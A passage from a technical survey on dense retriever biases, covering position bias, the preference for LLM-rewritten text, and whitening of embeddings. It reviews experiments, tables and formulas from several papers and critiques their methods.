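Giving positives and negatives the same average length is not enough to remove the term. Suppose 60% of positive recipes and 30% of negative recipes are short, and the percentages are reversed for essays. If positives and negatives are each half recipes and half essays, 45% of each group is short, but the best score still favours short recipes and long essays.

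Positives and negatives can differ in length without creating a surface term. If annotators read every document and judged only its meaning, a short and a long document with the same meaning would get the same label. Longer documents might still be relevant more often, but the meaning term would account for that. Real labels are less complete. Huang and colleagues note that the MS MARCO passages without a relevance label probably include some relevant ones. If two passages contain the same answer and annotators tend to mark only the shorter one as relevant, the longer one can be used as a negative. Shortness then predicts the label even among passages with the same meaning.

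The formula describes an ideal scorer with unlimited data. An actual dense retriever computes its score from two vectors of fixed size, so it can only approximate the ideal and may rely on a surface property more or less than the formula implies. The formula also depends on the choice of negatives, which matters for retrievers' preference for machine-written text.

The formula fits answer position less well than length, because most negatives contain no answer to the query. But training data can produce a position preference in a simpler way. If the answer is always in the first third of the document, an encoder that represents only that third has almost the same training loss as one that represents the whole document. Training therefore does little to make the encoder represent the rest, and the encoder fails only on queries about the end of a document.

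### Training on chosen positions

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park tested the effect of training data by training the same models on datasets that differed in where in the documents the answers appeared, but had the same number of examples and the same document lengths.

They divided Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters into three equal parts. For each part, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the whole article, the target part and a description of a person who might be searching, and had it write a query that only that part should answer. They used the same description, difficulty and desired query length for all three parts of an article, so that these would not vary with position.

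Many of the resulting 2.9 million queries could also be answered from another part. To remove them, Yu and colleagues had three rerankers score each query against each part separately, and kept a query only if every reranker scored the target part at least 0.3 higher than either of the others. They chose rerankers because *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* had found that answer position barely affected them, so the filter was unlikely to introduce the bias under study. It kept 481,236 queries, or 16%. A language model then checked whether only the target part contained the answer. This was true for 90% of the queries that passed the filter, compared with 51% of those for which some reranker had scored another part above the target.

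About 70% of the remaining queries were about the beginning of a document, so Yu and colleagues sampled from the remaining queries to create four training mixes. Three mixes had 40,945 examples each, and each of these covered only one position (the beginning, the middle or the end). The fourth had 40,935 examples, divided equally among the three positions. Within each mix, the five ranges of document length had equal numbers of documents.

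They trained eight language models on each mix, which made 32 retrievers. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion. They used the InfoNCE loss with a temperature of 0.05. The negatives for a query were the other documents in its batch, all from the same length range, so length was little help in telling them from the positive document.

To compare the retrievers, Yu and colleagues used the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI). One groups the test questions by the position of the answer, calculates nDCG@10 for each group, and takes

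PSI = 1 − (lowest group score / highest group score)

For example, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on beginnings, scored 0.672 on SQuAD questions whose answers start in the first 100 characters and 0.407 on those whose answers start after 500. These were its highest and lowest group scores, so its PSI is 0.39. A PSI of 0 means equal scores at every position, but those scores could all be low, so the index needs to be read together with the average nDCG@10.

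### Results of the four mixes

All eight models came to favour the position that their training data favoured. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on data that favoured the ends of texts instead of the beginnings, its score on answers nearest the start fell from 0.672 to 0.415, and its score on answers nearest the end rose from 0.407 to 0.702.

The table gives averages for three sets of test questions. The SQuAD questions and the questions about longer web pages come from *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*. The third set covers four subject areas of the PosIR benchmark. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PosIR to separate the effect of answer position from that of document length.

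| Training mix | SQuAD: nDCG@10 | SQuAD: PSI | Web: nDCG@10 | Web: PSI | PosIR: nDCG@10 | PosIR: PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.575 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.453 |
| Middle | 0.484 | 0.267 | 0.583 | 0.324 | 0.393 | 0.514 |
| End | 0.430 | 0.400 | 0.567 | 0.325 | 0.369 | 0.574 |
| Balanced | 0.496 | 0.101 | 0.640 | 0.113 | 0.428 | 0.186 |

(The SQuAD figures average all eight models. The others average the three that can read long enough texts: two sizes of ModernBERT, and Qwen3-0.6B.)

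Balanced training gave every model its lowest PSI on every test. Yu and colleagues report a reduction of 56–87%, but they compare the balanced mix with whichever skewed mix was worst for each model. The beginning mix is a more relevant baseline in practice, because ordinary training data favours beginnings. Compared with that mix, balanced training reduced PSI by 52–86% on SQuAD. On PosIR, it reduced Qwen3-0.6B's PSI by only 23%, from 0.341 to 0.261.

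The balanced mix achieved this greater consistency with little or no loss in average quality on these tests. On SQuAD, it had the highest mean nDCG@10 for five of the eight models and was within 0.007 of the best mix for the other three. On the web pages and PosIR, it had the highest mean for all three models.

The result was different on three BEIR datasets, where the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393, compared with 0.345 for the balanced models, 0.241 for those trained on middles and 0.220 for those trained on ends. The advantage came from HotpotQA and FEVER, where the evidence is usually near the start of the document. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced models did better, with 0.393 against 0.351. A preference for early positions therefore helps in collections that put the important facts first, and balanced training loses some of that benefit. A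 high score on such a benchmark is also weak evidence that a retriever can find answers elsewhere in a document.

### Position or content?

The beginning of a Wikipedia article usually defines its subject, and later parts give details. A retriever trained on beginnings might therefore have learned to favour definitions rather than early text. To test this, Yu and colleagues took new query–document pairs and moved the part with the answer to the beginning, middle or end of the document, without changing the rest of the text. They then calculated how much of the variation in average scores came from the answer's new position and how much from its original position in the article.

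For ModernBERT-base, position accounted for 83–92% of the variation after training on a skewed mix and 0.1% after balanced training. Moving an answer changed the average nDCG@10 by up to 0.377 after skewed training and by 0.007 after balanced training. Position also dominated for Qwen3-0.6B, but to a lesser degree. After training on beginnings, position accounted for 67% of the variation and the original part for 28%, so this model seems to have also learned something about the content of opening passages.

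The preference also affects cosine similarity. Yu and colleagues moved the relevant passage through ten positions in MS MARCO documents. With ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings, the document's average cosine with the query differed by 0.0215 between the best and worst positions. At the training temperature of 0.05, that difference multiplies a document's odds in the softmax by about 1.5. After balanced training, the difference was 0.0019.

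This bias can also affect the answers a search-based system gives. Yu and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-8B answer SQuAD questions using only the passage that each version of Qwen3-0.6B ranked first. They scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With the retriever trained on beginnings, F1 was 52.3 for questions whose answers came earliest in the passage and 28.9 for those whose answers came latest. With the balanced retriever, the scores were 47.5 and 45.4.

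### Does the architecture cause position bias?

Position bias may also come from the network's design, for example from attention, which sets how much each token contributes to another token's vector. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) studied mGTE, a multilingual encoder that uses the vector of a special start token as the document's embedding. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order, and compared its embedding with that of each article alone. In German documents made of three articles, the average cosine similarity was 0.94 for the first article and 0.43 for the second and third.

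Schuhmacher and colleagues found that mGTE's start token gave more attention to the first 128-token block of text than to any later block. When they made the start token's attention equal across blocks in the later layers, without retraining, the first article became less similar to the whole text and later articles became more similar to it. Attention therefore accounts for some of the preference for early text, though they describe the match between attention and similarity as only partial.

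However, training sets the weights that produce the attention pattern, so uneven attention may be how a learned preference operates rather than its original cause. The differences between languages also point to training. In English documents made of three articles, mGTE's average cosines were 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64, a much smaller decline than in German. The network is the same for both languages, so its design alone can't easily explain the difference. The bias also doesn't require a special start token, since Schuhmacher and colleagues found it in jina-v3 too, which averages the vectors of all the tokens.

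A related explanation is positional encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token is. The eight models that Yu and colleagues trained use several kinds of encoding, and all of them followed their training data. One of them, a version of TinyLlama, has no explicit positional encoding, but each of its tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, which reveals position indirectly.

Every token in BERT can attend to the whole text, so without positional encoding BERT has no information about word order. Yu and colleagues trained it without this encoding on the beginning, end and balanced mixes, and tested it on SQuAD questions grouped by how late the answer appears. With normal encoding, nDCG@10 had fallen by about 0.030 with each later group after training on beginnings, and had risen by 0.048 after training on ends. Without the encoding, both slopes were close to zero, although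 the retrievers still worked. A model evidently needs positional information to develop a preference, but the training data determine whether it favours beginnings or ends.

Pooling had less influence. Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base with four pooling methods, and each version favoured the position that its training data did.

Existing retrievers are harder to compare because they differ in both design and training data. Zeng and colleagues tested ten and found no clear link between position sensitivity and model size, vector length, type of attention or pooling method. For example, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and NV-Embed-v2 have the same vector length and type of attention, and both average their token vectors, but their PSIs on PosIR's longest documents were 0.22 and 0.81. The two designs don't match exactly, because NV-Embed-v2 has an extra layer before the averaging. Ten models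 are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of any one design choice.

### When does the bias begin?

If position bias came only from relevance labels, it should be absent before fine-tuning. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Dwell in the Beginning* by following one model, a version of the language model T5 that accepts up to 2,048 tokens, through three stages of training.

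The first stage was ordinary language-model training, in which T5 learned to fill gaps in MS MARCO documents. Afterwards it filled gaps about equally well throughout a document, and its embedding of a whole document was about equally similar to its embedding of each tenth of that document.

The second stage was contrastive training without relevance labels. Each matching pair consisted of two random excerpts from the same document, each 10–50% of the document's length. After this stage, a document's embedding was most similar to that of its first tenth, and similarity tended to decline towards the end of the document. In the third stage, Coelho and colleagues fine-tuned the model on MS MARCO's relevance labels, and further fine-tuning on them strengthened the preference for early text. This fits the labels, because relevant passages in MS MARCO tend to come early in their documents. In a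 sample of 75,000 documents, half of the relevant passages started before character 746.

Relevance labels alone don't easily explain the bias in the second stage, which used no labels and took excerpts equally from all parts of the documents. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from how people write for the web. Opening paragraphs often summarise the rest, so an encoder that gives them more weight is more likely to match a random excerpt. On this view, the source of the bias is the documents in the training data rather than the labels.

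This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The encoder receives each excerpt separately, and most excerpts start somewhere in the middle of a page. The explanation therefore requires the early words of an excerpt to be more informative wherever it comes from on the page, not just in the opening paragraphs. Coelho and colleagues did not test this, for example by shuffling the paragraphs before taking excerpts, so their results don't rule out a contribution from the architecture. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) mentions another suggested cause, which is that preprocessing truncates long inputs. An encoder trained on truncated texts gets less training on late passages.

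Yu and colleagues also found that language-model training alone leaves only a weak preference. Before fine-tuning, ModernBERT-base's embedding of a document was slightly more similar to its early parts, and cosine similarity varied by 0.032 across ten parts. Fine-tuning on beginnings increased this range to 0.259. Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings were initially more similar to the end of a document, probably because the model uses the last token's vector as the embedding, but training on beginnings reversed this.

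However, none of the eight models had gone through the kind of contrastive pretraining that Coelho and colleagues studied, as many embedding models in use have. The results therefore don't show whether a balanced set of about 41,000 examples could undo a preference learned in that pretraining.

### What balanced training leaves behind

After balanced training, the average PSI on SQuAD was still 0.10. Some of this may not come from position bias, since BM25, which ignores word order, has a PSI of 0.06 on the SQuAD questions, going by its scores in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*. On the web pages, BM25's PSI is only 0.01, while the balanced retrievers average 0.11, so most of the remaining sensitivity there probably comes from the retrievers.

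Some models also kept part of their original position bias after training. When Yu and colleagues moved relevant passages through MS MARCO documents, GPT-2-medium's cosine similarity was highest with the passage at the very end, even after training on data where the relevant text came at the beginning. Training on balanced positions reduced the variation in its cosine similarity only from 0.0076 to 0.0060. Yet its rankings on SQuAD had followed the positions in the training data, as the other models' rankings had, so a test of rankings can miss a bias that remains in the embeddings.

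Because GPT-4o-mini generated the queries, the retrievers may have learned some quirk of its style. Queries about endings might, for example, be worded differently from queries about beginnings. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the preferences also appeared on the SQuAD questions, which people wrote. Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned only on English, on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. The position preferences carried over, with PSIs of 0.44 to 0.53 after skewed training and 0.17 after balanced training.

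These tests don't show how well balancing would work with training queries written by people. The filter kept only queries that one third of an article could answer, but people also ask about a document's overall subject or need facts from several parts of it. Those queries have no single position to balance. All the training documents were English Wikipedia articles of at most 8,192 characters, so the effect of balancing on much longer or less orderly documents is unknown.

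Yu and colleagues also left out hard negatives, the non-matching documents chosen for their resemblance to matching ones, because the method of choosing them could depend on position. If a retriever that gives more weight to early text selects the negatives, it will tend to pick documents whose opening resembles the query. The negatives will then differ from the positives in where the similar text appears, even if the positives are perfectly balanced. This could matter in practice because many retrievers are trained on hard negatives.

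Finally, balancing a property requires a record of it. Yu and colleagues could balance positions because they knew which part of the article each query came from. MS MARCO doesn't directly mark where in a document the answer is, so Coelho and colleagues had to locate it by matching documents against a separate collection of passages. Length is easier to record, since a program can count words. But the derivation requires length to be balanced among documents with the same meaning, and few datasets contain enough of those to check.

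## Why do some retrievers prefer text written by language models?

Researchers can get documents with the same meaning but different surface properties by having a language model rewrite existing ones. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) mixed such rewrites with the human-written originals and found that dense retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher. They called this preference source bias. Researchers have since proposed several causes, including relevance labels, the shorter length of the rewrites and the predictability of machine-written text, and in some experiments they have tested one cause against another.

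### Paired texts and two measures

Dai and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia documents). The model did not have the queries, so it could not tailor the rewrites to them. Each rewrite got the relevance label of its original. *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 16 datasets, most of them from BEIR. All ten neural models it tested favoured the rewrites on average, while BM25 favoured the originals.

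Both papers measure the preference by Relative Δ. One searches the mixed collection and calculates nDCG twice from the same ranking, once counting only human-written documents as relevant (H) and once counting only machine-written ones (M):

Relative Δ = (H − M) / (½(H + M)) × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means that the retriever favours machine-written text. Its size depends heavily on how many top ranks the metric includes. If a retriever always puts the machine version of the right document first and the human version second, Relative Δ is −200% for nDCG@1 but only −45% for nDCG@5.

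Huang and colleagues use another measure, ΔNDSR@5, which compares the sources of the top five results regardless of relevance. Ranks are weighted as in nDCG. ΔNDSR@5 is the human-written documents' share of the total weight minus the machine-written documents' share, so it lies between −1 and 1. If machine-written documents take the first two ranks and human-written ones take the other three, the machine-written share is 0.553, the human-written share is 0.447, and ΔNDSR@5 is −0.106.

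### Which retrievers have the preference?

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. Five of the retrievers were fine-tuned on relevance labels, mainly from MS MARCO. All 70 of their ΔNDSR@5 values were negative, and 61 were statistically significant. Each of the five retrievers had an average between −0.099 and −0.115, about the same as in the example above.

The other eight had no common preference. SimCSE, which is trained without relevance labels, favoured human-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets. Among the general-purpose embedding models, BCE favoured human-written text on 12 datasets and GTE favoured machine-written text on 13. Source bias is therefore not a general property of neural retrievers. But the groups differ in many ways besides relevance labels, and some general-purpose models were probably trained partly on retrieval data, so we can't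 conclude from this comparison that the labels cause the bias.

Huang and colleagues therefore took three unsupervised retrievers and fine-tuned them on MS MARCO. Averaging their results over the 14 datasets gives these figures:

| Retriever | ΔNDSR@5 before | ΔNDSR@5 after | Datasets with a shift towards machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.019 | −0.066 | 11 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | −0.020 | −0.107 | 10 |
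| SimCSE | +0.167 | −0.089 | 13 |

On MS MARCO, Contriever moved from +0.280 to +0.012, so it lost nearly all of its preference for human-written text but did not come to prefer machine-written text. The eight shifts towards human-written text all occurred where the retriever had initially favoured machine-written text. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever went from −0.273 to −0.004. Fine-tuning seems to replace varied preferences with a mild one for machine-written text, rather than shifting every retriever by the same amount in the same direction.

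Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also compared retrievers at different stages of training. They started from Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever, which learns from automatically generated queries. They tested each one without fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, and after fine-tuning on SciFact or NQ320K, using either the original documents or Llama 2's rewrites. The table gives Relative Δ for nDCG@1, in percent:

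| Retriever and test collection | No fine-tuning | MS MARCO | Same collection, originals | Same collection, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
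| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

(The formula printed in the paper omits the factor ½, but its figures include it.)

Without fine-tuning, the preferences were mixed here too. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO reversed Contriever's preference on both collections. Xion and Nejdl describe the shift towards machine-written text as consistent, but both versions of AugTriever shifted towards human-written text on NQ320K.

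Some of the large percentages are also calculated from very few queries. Before MS MARCO training, AugTriever TQGen+ put the human version of a correct SciFact document first for 65 of the 300 queries and the machine version first for 73. After training, the counts were 9 and 20. The training made the retriever much worse on this collection, so its change of preference is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' results are better evidence, because all three of their retrievers had a higher average nDCG@5 after fine-tuning.

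The last two columns offer a cleaner comparison because the two sets of training data have the same queries and differ only in the source of the documents. In all eight rows, results were more favourable to machine-written text after training on rewrites than after training on originals. Style may not explain all of this difference. The training documents came from the collections that the retrievers then searched, so the retrievers may also have learned particular documents in the version used for training. Three of the four retrievers trained on the original SciFact abstracts still favoured the rewrites, so training on human-written text does not guarantee a preference for it.

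### Do the paired texts differ in length or content?

Cocktail's rewrites are usually shorter than the originals, by about 6% on MS MARCO and 19% on the financial collection FiQA. Dense retrievers tend to favour short documents, so source bias could be a preference for shorter text.

To test whether brevity explains the preference, Huang and colleagues had a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write new versions that were on average 3–45% longer than the originals, depending on the dataset. The average ΔNDSR@5 of the five retrievers trained on relevance labels went from −0.105 to −0.047, but 64 of the 70 values were still negative, so brevity can't account for the whole preference. It may account for a substantial part, though some of the change could come from switching language models. The old versions were shorter than the originals and the new ones were longer, so the preference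 at equal length probably lies between the two averages.

Rewriting could also change the content. In *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared originals and rewrites without knowing which was which, and judged which was more relevant to a query. By majority vote, they rated 356 of 360 pairs equally relevant and preferred the rewrite in the other four.

A retriever may score two passages differently even when a reader would find them equally relevant. A rewrite that drops a side remark still answers the query, but its embedding could be closer to the query's because the remark no longer contributes to the pooled vector. Dai and colleagues similarly suggested that machine-written text has "more focused semantics" and less noise.

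If the rewrites were easier to match with queries, one might expect retrievers to do better on a collection made up only of rewrites. On SciFact, three of the four dense retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had a higher nDCG@1 on the rewrites than on the originals. On NQ320K, where the rewrites were 13% shorter, all four did slightly worse, with Contriever, for example, scoring 0.571 on the rewrites and 0.582 on the originals. These mixed results are some evidence against a general advantage in clarity, but they are not conclusive, because such an advantage would also make the competing documents clearer.

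### What relevance labels might teach

If fine-tuning on relevance labels causes the preference, the relevant passages in the training data should resemble machine-written text in some way. Huang and colleagues looked at two properties. One is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p(word | preceding words) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The other property is how rare a passage's words are. A word's rarity is the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by one plus the number that contain the word, and a passage's score is the median rarity of its words.

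They compared the MS MARCO passages labelled relevant to at least one training query with the rest of the collection, from which training usually draws hard negatives. The differences had the same signs as those between machine-written and human-written passages:

| Comparison | Perplexity | Rarity of words |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages minus the rest | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Machine-written minus human-written | −0.27 | +0.15 |

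(Differences in means, in standard deviations.)

Huang and colleagues suggest that relevant passages tend to come from polished, edited sources, while the rest of the collection is more mixed. They also found that, for most datasets, the average shift in embeddings from human-written to machine-written versions pointed in a similar direction to the average shift from negatives to positives.

This parallel doesn't establish that relevance labels favor machine-like text. In the derivation of the best possible score, a surface property matters only if it differs between positives and negatives with the same meaning. The relevant passages also differ in subject from the rest of MS MARCO, and subject affects both perplexity and vocabulary.

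### Changing the negatives

Changing the training data is a stronger test. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MS MARCO several times, varying only the choice of negatives. In one version, each query's negatives were the passages relevant to other queries in the same batch. Positives and negatives then came from the same pool, so a property that relevant passages share, such as fluency, could not separate them on average. The standard version added one hard negative per query from the whole collection, and a third version used only that hard negative.

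| Negatives | ΔNDSR@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus a hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| A hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A hard negative chosen from other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row tests whether the difficulty of hard negatives or their source caused the stronger preference, since they differ from ordinary negatives in both. When BM25 picked the hard negatives from passages that were relevant to other queries, the preference was as weak as without hard negatives. This suggests that the source was the cause, not the difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the negatives can also change how many are unlabelled relevant passages and how much they overlap with the query's topic, so the experiment doesn't isolate fluency or any other single property.

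The average of −0.023 makes the improvement look larger than it is, because positive and negative values partly cancel. With other queries' relevant passages as negatives, ΔNDSR@5 was +0.041 on DL20, a set of web search queries, but −0.182 on the biomedical collection TREC-COVID. The average absolute preference in three training runs was 0.041–0.053, compared with 0.085–0.099 for the standard version, so by this measure the change roughly halved source bias.

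Average nDCG@5 was 0.018 lower than with the standard version, though the change varied by dataset. The score fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on DL19, another set of web queries, and from 0.418 to 0.350 on Touché-2020, a set of arguments. It was unchanged on MS MARCO and slightly higher on four other datasets. The control recovered little of the lost quality, so the retriever seems to learn something useful, along with the bias, from hard negatives drawn from the wider collection.

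Source bias can also arise without MS MARCO's labels. Huang and colleagues tested DPR, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions (NQ), which pairs Google queries with Wikipedia passages. It favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263. But Xion and Nejdl's retrievers all favoured human-written text after training on the original documents of NQ320K, which is based on the same queries. The negatives may explain the difference. Xion and Nejdl mention no hard negatives, so their negatives were probably other queries' relevant documents, as in Huang and colleagues' least biased version. The difference may also arise because Xion and Nejdl tested on the collection they had trained on. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

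### Predictability as a rival explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that retrievers treat low perplexity itself as a sign of relevance. Retrievers are built on language models, and language models produce text with low perplexity, so machine-written documents would get higher scores than human-written ones with the same meaning.

One experiment varied perplexity by having Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. But these correlations were calculated from the averages for each temperature, which hide differences between individual documents, so they don't measure how strongly perplexity affects one document's score.

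Wang and colleagues then estimated the causal effect by two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source alone (human or machine). The second stage predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. Because the source has only two values, the estimate amounts to a ratio:

β = (mean score of machine versions − mean score of human versions) / (mean perplexity of machine versions − mean perplexity of human versions)

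Suppose the machine-written versions score 0.2 higher and their perplexity is 0.4 lower. The estimate is then −0.5, so each additional unit of perplexity lowers the score by 0.5. Across six retrievers and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, and ten of those were significant at the 5% level. Neither positive estimate was significant.

The method assumes that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity. If rewriting also shortens the text or changes its vocabulary, the estimated effect of perplexity includes the effects of those changes. Whenever machine-written versions have lower perplexity and higher scores, β must be negative, whatever raised the scores. The estimate therefore expresses source bias in units of perplexity, but can't show whether perplexity or something else causes it.

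Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the effect. Let L₁ be the loss for predicting hidden words in a document, let L₂ be minus the document's retrieval score, and let d stand for the embeddings of its tokens. They prove that, under certain conditions,

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

where K contains only positive numbers and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A small change to any coordinate that makes the document more predictable then also raises its score. The conditions are demanding. For example, the averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant document must point in exactly the same direction, and fine-tuning must leave the match between the encoder and its word-predicting layer intact. The proof also replaces the softmax with a simpler function and covers only encoders that average their token vectors.

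The theory implies that better language modelling improves a retriever's rankings and strengthens its source bias. This fits Cocktail's results, where neural models with better rankings tended to favour machine-written text more (the correlation between ranking quality and Relative Δ was −0.80). But Huang and colleagues found that adding hard negatives from the whole collection also raised both ranking quality and source bias, which suggests another reason for the pattern.

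### Testing the perplexity explanation

Two later results are evidence against perplexity as the main cause. In one, Huang and colleagues calculated the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score over about 57.6 million query–document pairs, after putting each query's scores on a common scale. For five retrievers, the correlation was between −0.033 and −0.021. Squaring −0.033 shows that perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The negative sign matches Wang and colleagues' prediction, however, and most of the variation comes from what the documents are about, so perplexity could still determine which of two versions of a document scores higher while explaining very little across a whole collection.

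Xion and Nejdl avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder to measure perplexity from the retriever's own representations. For each query, they checked whether the retriever gave the lower-perplexity version the higher score. If retrievers favoured predictable text, this should happen in well over half of the pairs. It happened in 42.2% of SciFact pairs for Contriever without fine-tuning and in 46.1% after training on MS MARCO. The results for E5 and for NQ320K were also near or below 50%.

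The 46.1% figure is more informative because Contriever favours machine-written text after that training, so there is a preference to explain. However, BERT's layer may no longer fit an encoder whose weights have changed, in which case its perplexities could be mostly noise. This is a concern for Contriever because it was the exception when Wang and colleagues attached the same kind of layer to their retrievers and found a relation between language modelling and ranking quality. The test is therefore good evidence against a preference for text that the retriever itself can predict easily, but weaker evidence against an effect of perplexity measured by an outside model.

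Another difficulty is that SimCSE, an unsupervised retriever, mostly favoured human-written text. Unsupervised retrievers also start from pretrained language models, so a preference inherited from language modelling should appear in them even without training on relevance labels. Perplexity can still play a part if it is one of several properties that training on relevance labels reinforces. Retrievers would then learn to favour fluent text during fine-tuning, and perplexity would be an imperfect measure of what they had learned.

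### Correcting scores for perplexity

Wang and colleagues use their estimate to correct rankings without retraining. Their method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each document's score:

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Since β is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of less predictable documents. β was estimated from 128 pairs of original and rewritten documents from DL19's training data, and the correction was then used to re-rank the top ten results on DL19 and two other collections.

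On TREC-COVID, CDC reduced source bias for all six retrievers. ANCE's Relative Δ for nDCG@3, for example, went from −33.6% to −1.9%. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, CDC overcorrected, and four of the six retrievers ended up with a larger bias than before, now in favour of human-written text. TAS-B, for example, went from −1.9% to +23.5%. This is probably because β differs between collections. For BERT and RoBERTa, the DL19 estimate was about four times as large as the SCIDOCS estimate. The correction lowered nDCG@3 by less than 0.02 in all but one case, BERT on TREC-COVID, where the score fell from 0.537 to 0.459.

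CDC's successes don't show that perplexity causes source bias. Human-written documents usually have higher perplexity, so a bonus for perplexity will raise their rank whatever property the retriever had responded to. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on five datasets, CDC left 64.5% of the original bias, while removing a machine-text direction from the embeddings left 51.2%.

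## What does whitening do to a spurious feature?

Whitening can be applied without first identifying the spurious feature, whereas correcting scores for perplexity works only if perplexity, or something close to it, is already known to be the problem. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives a collection of embeddings zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates, and it can be computed without labels. It weakens the influence of a spurious feature that accounts for much of the variation among embeddings, because it removes the advantage that large variation gives. It does not protect against a spurious feature that is simply a good predictor of the training labels.

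### The transformation

The mean μ of a collection of embeddings is the vector of their coordinate averages. The covariance matrix Σ has one row and one column per coordinate. Its entry for coordinates i and j is the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) over all embeddings x in the collection. The diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together.

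An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it stretches. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue equals the variance of the embeddings along its eigenvector. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and the diagonal of Λ holds the eigenvalues, then Σ = UΛUᵀ. Whitening computes

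z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, finds the embedding's position along each eigenvector, and divides each position by the standard deviation √λ in that direction. *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to sentence embeddings from BERT and three related models in fewer than ten lines of code.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The covariance matrix then has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. Suppose the first direction tracks a text's length and the second tracks whether it gives a cooking time. The query asks for a cooking time. Document A gives one and is of average length, while document B is long and gives none.

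| | Original embedding | Position along the eigenvectors (length, time) | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (4, 2) | (4.24, 1.41) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Document A | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Document B | (2, 4) | (4.24, −1.41) | (1.41, −1.41) |

Before whitening, the cosine with the query is 0.32 for A and 0.80 for B. The dot product of the query and B is 18 − 2. The 18 comes from their similar length, and the −2 comes from their disagreement about the cooking time. Whitening reduces the length term from 18 to 2, so the dot product and B's cosine both fall to 0. A's cosine rises to 0.71, and A ranks first.

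Length would dominate most comparisons in this collection. For two texts drawn at random, the variance of the dot product is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is 81 + 1 here, so the length direction accounts for 99% of that variance even though its standard deviation is only three times the other direction's.

If the useful direction in the example had the larger variance and length had the smaller, whitening would shrink the useful direction and amplify length. Whitening uses only the embeddings' variances, which contain no information about relevance.

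### Standardization, PCA and ZCA

Standardization is a simpler procedure that subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This equalises the variances of the coordinates, but not the variance in every direction, as whitening does. In the example, standardization divides both coordinates by √5, which leaves every cosine unchanged. The coordinates still have a correlation of 0.8, and the variances along the eigenvectors are now 1.8 and 0.2, still in the ratio 9 to 1.

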